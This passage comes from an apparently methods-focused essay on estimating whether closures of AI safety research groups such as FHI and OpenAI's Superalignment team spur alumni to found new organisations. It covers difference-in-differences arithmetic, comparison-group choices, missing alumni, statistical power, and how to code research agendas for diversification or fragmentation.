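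The earlier lists provide the "before" part of the comparison. An analyst can't use the same people's founding rates while they were still employed, because anyone who had left to found an organisation would no longer be on the list. Suppose the rate at the groups that later closed was 1.0 per 100 person-years for the earlier lists and 3.75 for the later ones, while at the surviving groups it rose from 0.8 to 1.5. The extra increase is

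$$(3.75 - 1.0) - (1.5 - 0.8) = 2.05 \text{ per 100 person-years,}$$

or about 3.3 foundings over 160 person-years. This is smaller than the 3.6 from the simple comparison because the closed groups already had a slightly higher rate.

As with the émigré chemists' patents, the calculation assumes that both kinds of group would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Babina tested the equivalent assumption in a study of American public companies. On average, 1.5% of their employees left for start-ups within three years. After unexpected industry downturns, departures to start-ups rose more at companies with heavier debts, by 21% for a difference of one standard deviation in debt. The heavily indebted companies showed no such rise before the downturns or after unexpected booms. For alignment groups, the analyst could repeat the calculation as if each closure had happened three years earlier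 and check that no effect appears.

### What could still go wrong

Starting with too late a staff list would change the measured dispersal from FHI. A list from April 2024 would miss GovAI, while one from the summer of 2020, before the hiring freeze, would include it.

Excluding leaders is harder to justify for small research groups. It would make sense to exclude Ilya Sutskever from a study of OpenAI's Superalignment team, because his vote to dismiss the chief executive may have affected what happened to the team. But excluding him would also remove Safe Superintelligence, one of the few organisations that anyone from the team founded. The analyst should therefore report results both with and without leaders.

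People at surviving groups can also lose their jobs. Røed and Skogstrøm estimated that about 21% of the people in their stable firms did. If losing a job has the same effect everywhere, the measured 3.7 points are 79% of the full effect, which would be $3.7/0.79 \approx 4.7$ points. In AI safety, OpenAI has survived but has repeatedly broken up safety teams, so its staff would make a poor comparison group.

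Babina and Howell found in *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D* that when companies spend more on research, more employees leave to join the founding teams of start-ups, often in other industries. Fast-growing AI companies may therefore also produce many founders without closing any groups, which would hide part of the effect of closures elsewhere.

The easiest way to find failed ventures is to start with the people and ask what each of them did. The analyst can then check old web pages, company registers and lists of discontinued projects, such as the "graveyard" in *Map of AI Safety v2*. Surveys also help, though people whose organisations failed may be less willing to reply. In one survey, several MATS alumni reported starting organisations to pursue a particular agenda.

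Tracing only the better-known alumni, as histories of FHI tend to do, could also inflate the founding rate. If the analyst can't find ten of the 40 people in the invented example and drops them, the same six foundings are divided by only 120 person-years, and the rate rises from 3.75 to 5 per 100 person-years. It is better to give a range, with one figure assuming the missing people founded nothing and the other assuming they founded organisations at the same rate as the rest.

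Money and practical help for founders increased while these groups were closing. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that funders used to hold back the growth of new organisations and that incubators arrived later than the field needed them. He credits Halcyon Futures, which supports new organisations, with helping to launch Miles Brundage's AVERI. People who left OpenAI in 2020 probably had less such help. Comparing people in the same years accounts for this difference unless funders prefer founders from famous groups that have closed.

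There may never be enough foundings to tell whether people from closed groups found organisations more often than others. An analyst would need about 1,600 person-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1.5 to 3 foundings per 100 person-years at the usual 5% significance threshold. That means following roughly 400 people from closed groups for four years, and another 400 for comparison. The field had only about 600 full-time technical people in 2025. Colleagues also tend to found organisations together and face the same circumstances, so 40 people from one institute provide less information than 40 people from 40 institutes. Røed and Skogstrøm had 148 bankrupt firms in their sample of men, whereas AI safety has had only a few closures.

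### Joining the records to publications

The coded agendas would be useful even if the founding rate remained uncertain, because every alumnus who stays in research has an agenda but few start an organization. Researchers can also use them to test separately for diversification and fragmentation.

There would be evidence of *diversification* if the number, balance and difference of agendas rose more among the alumni than among their matches at surviving groups. The analyst could measure this with Stirling's formula and check the coders' work against the distance between papers' texts. Organisations that closed within a year should count only for the time they existed. The calculation should also include people who left research. In Norway, 26% of the men and 49% of the women from bankrupt firms had no work at all in 2005, compared with 10% and 18% from stable firms. If a closure has a similar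 effect on researchers, it could end more lines of research than it starts.

*Fragmentation* would appear among former colleagues who still share an agenda. Suppose the coders classify four of the six new organisations as inherited, which gives six pairs. If the organisations in only one pair cite each other's new work after three years, compared with half of similar pairs at surviving groups, the closure has probably broken useful links. If five of the six pairs do, the agenda has spread to four organisations that still mostly draw on each other's work. Six pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, so the analyst should also compare pairs of individual researchers, including those who took jobs elsewhere.
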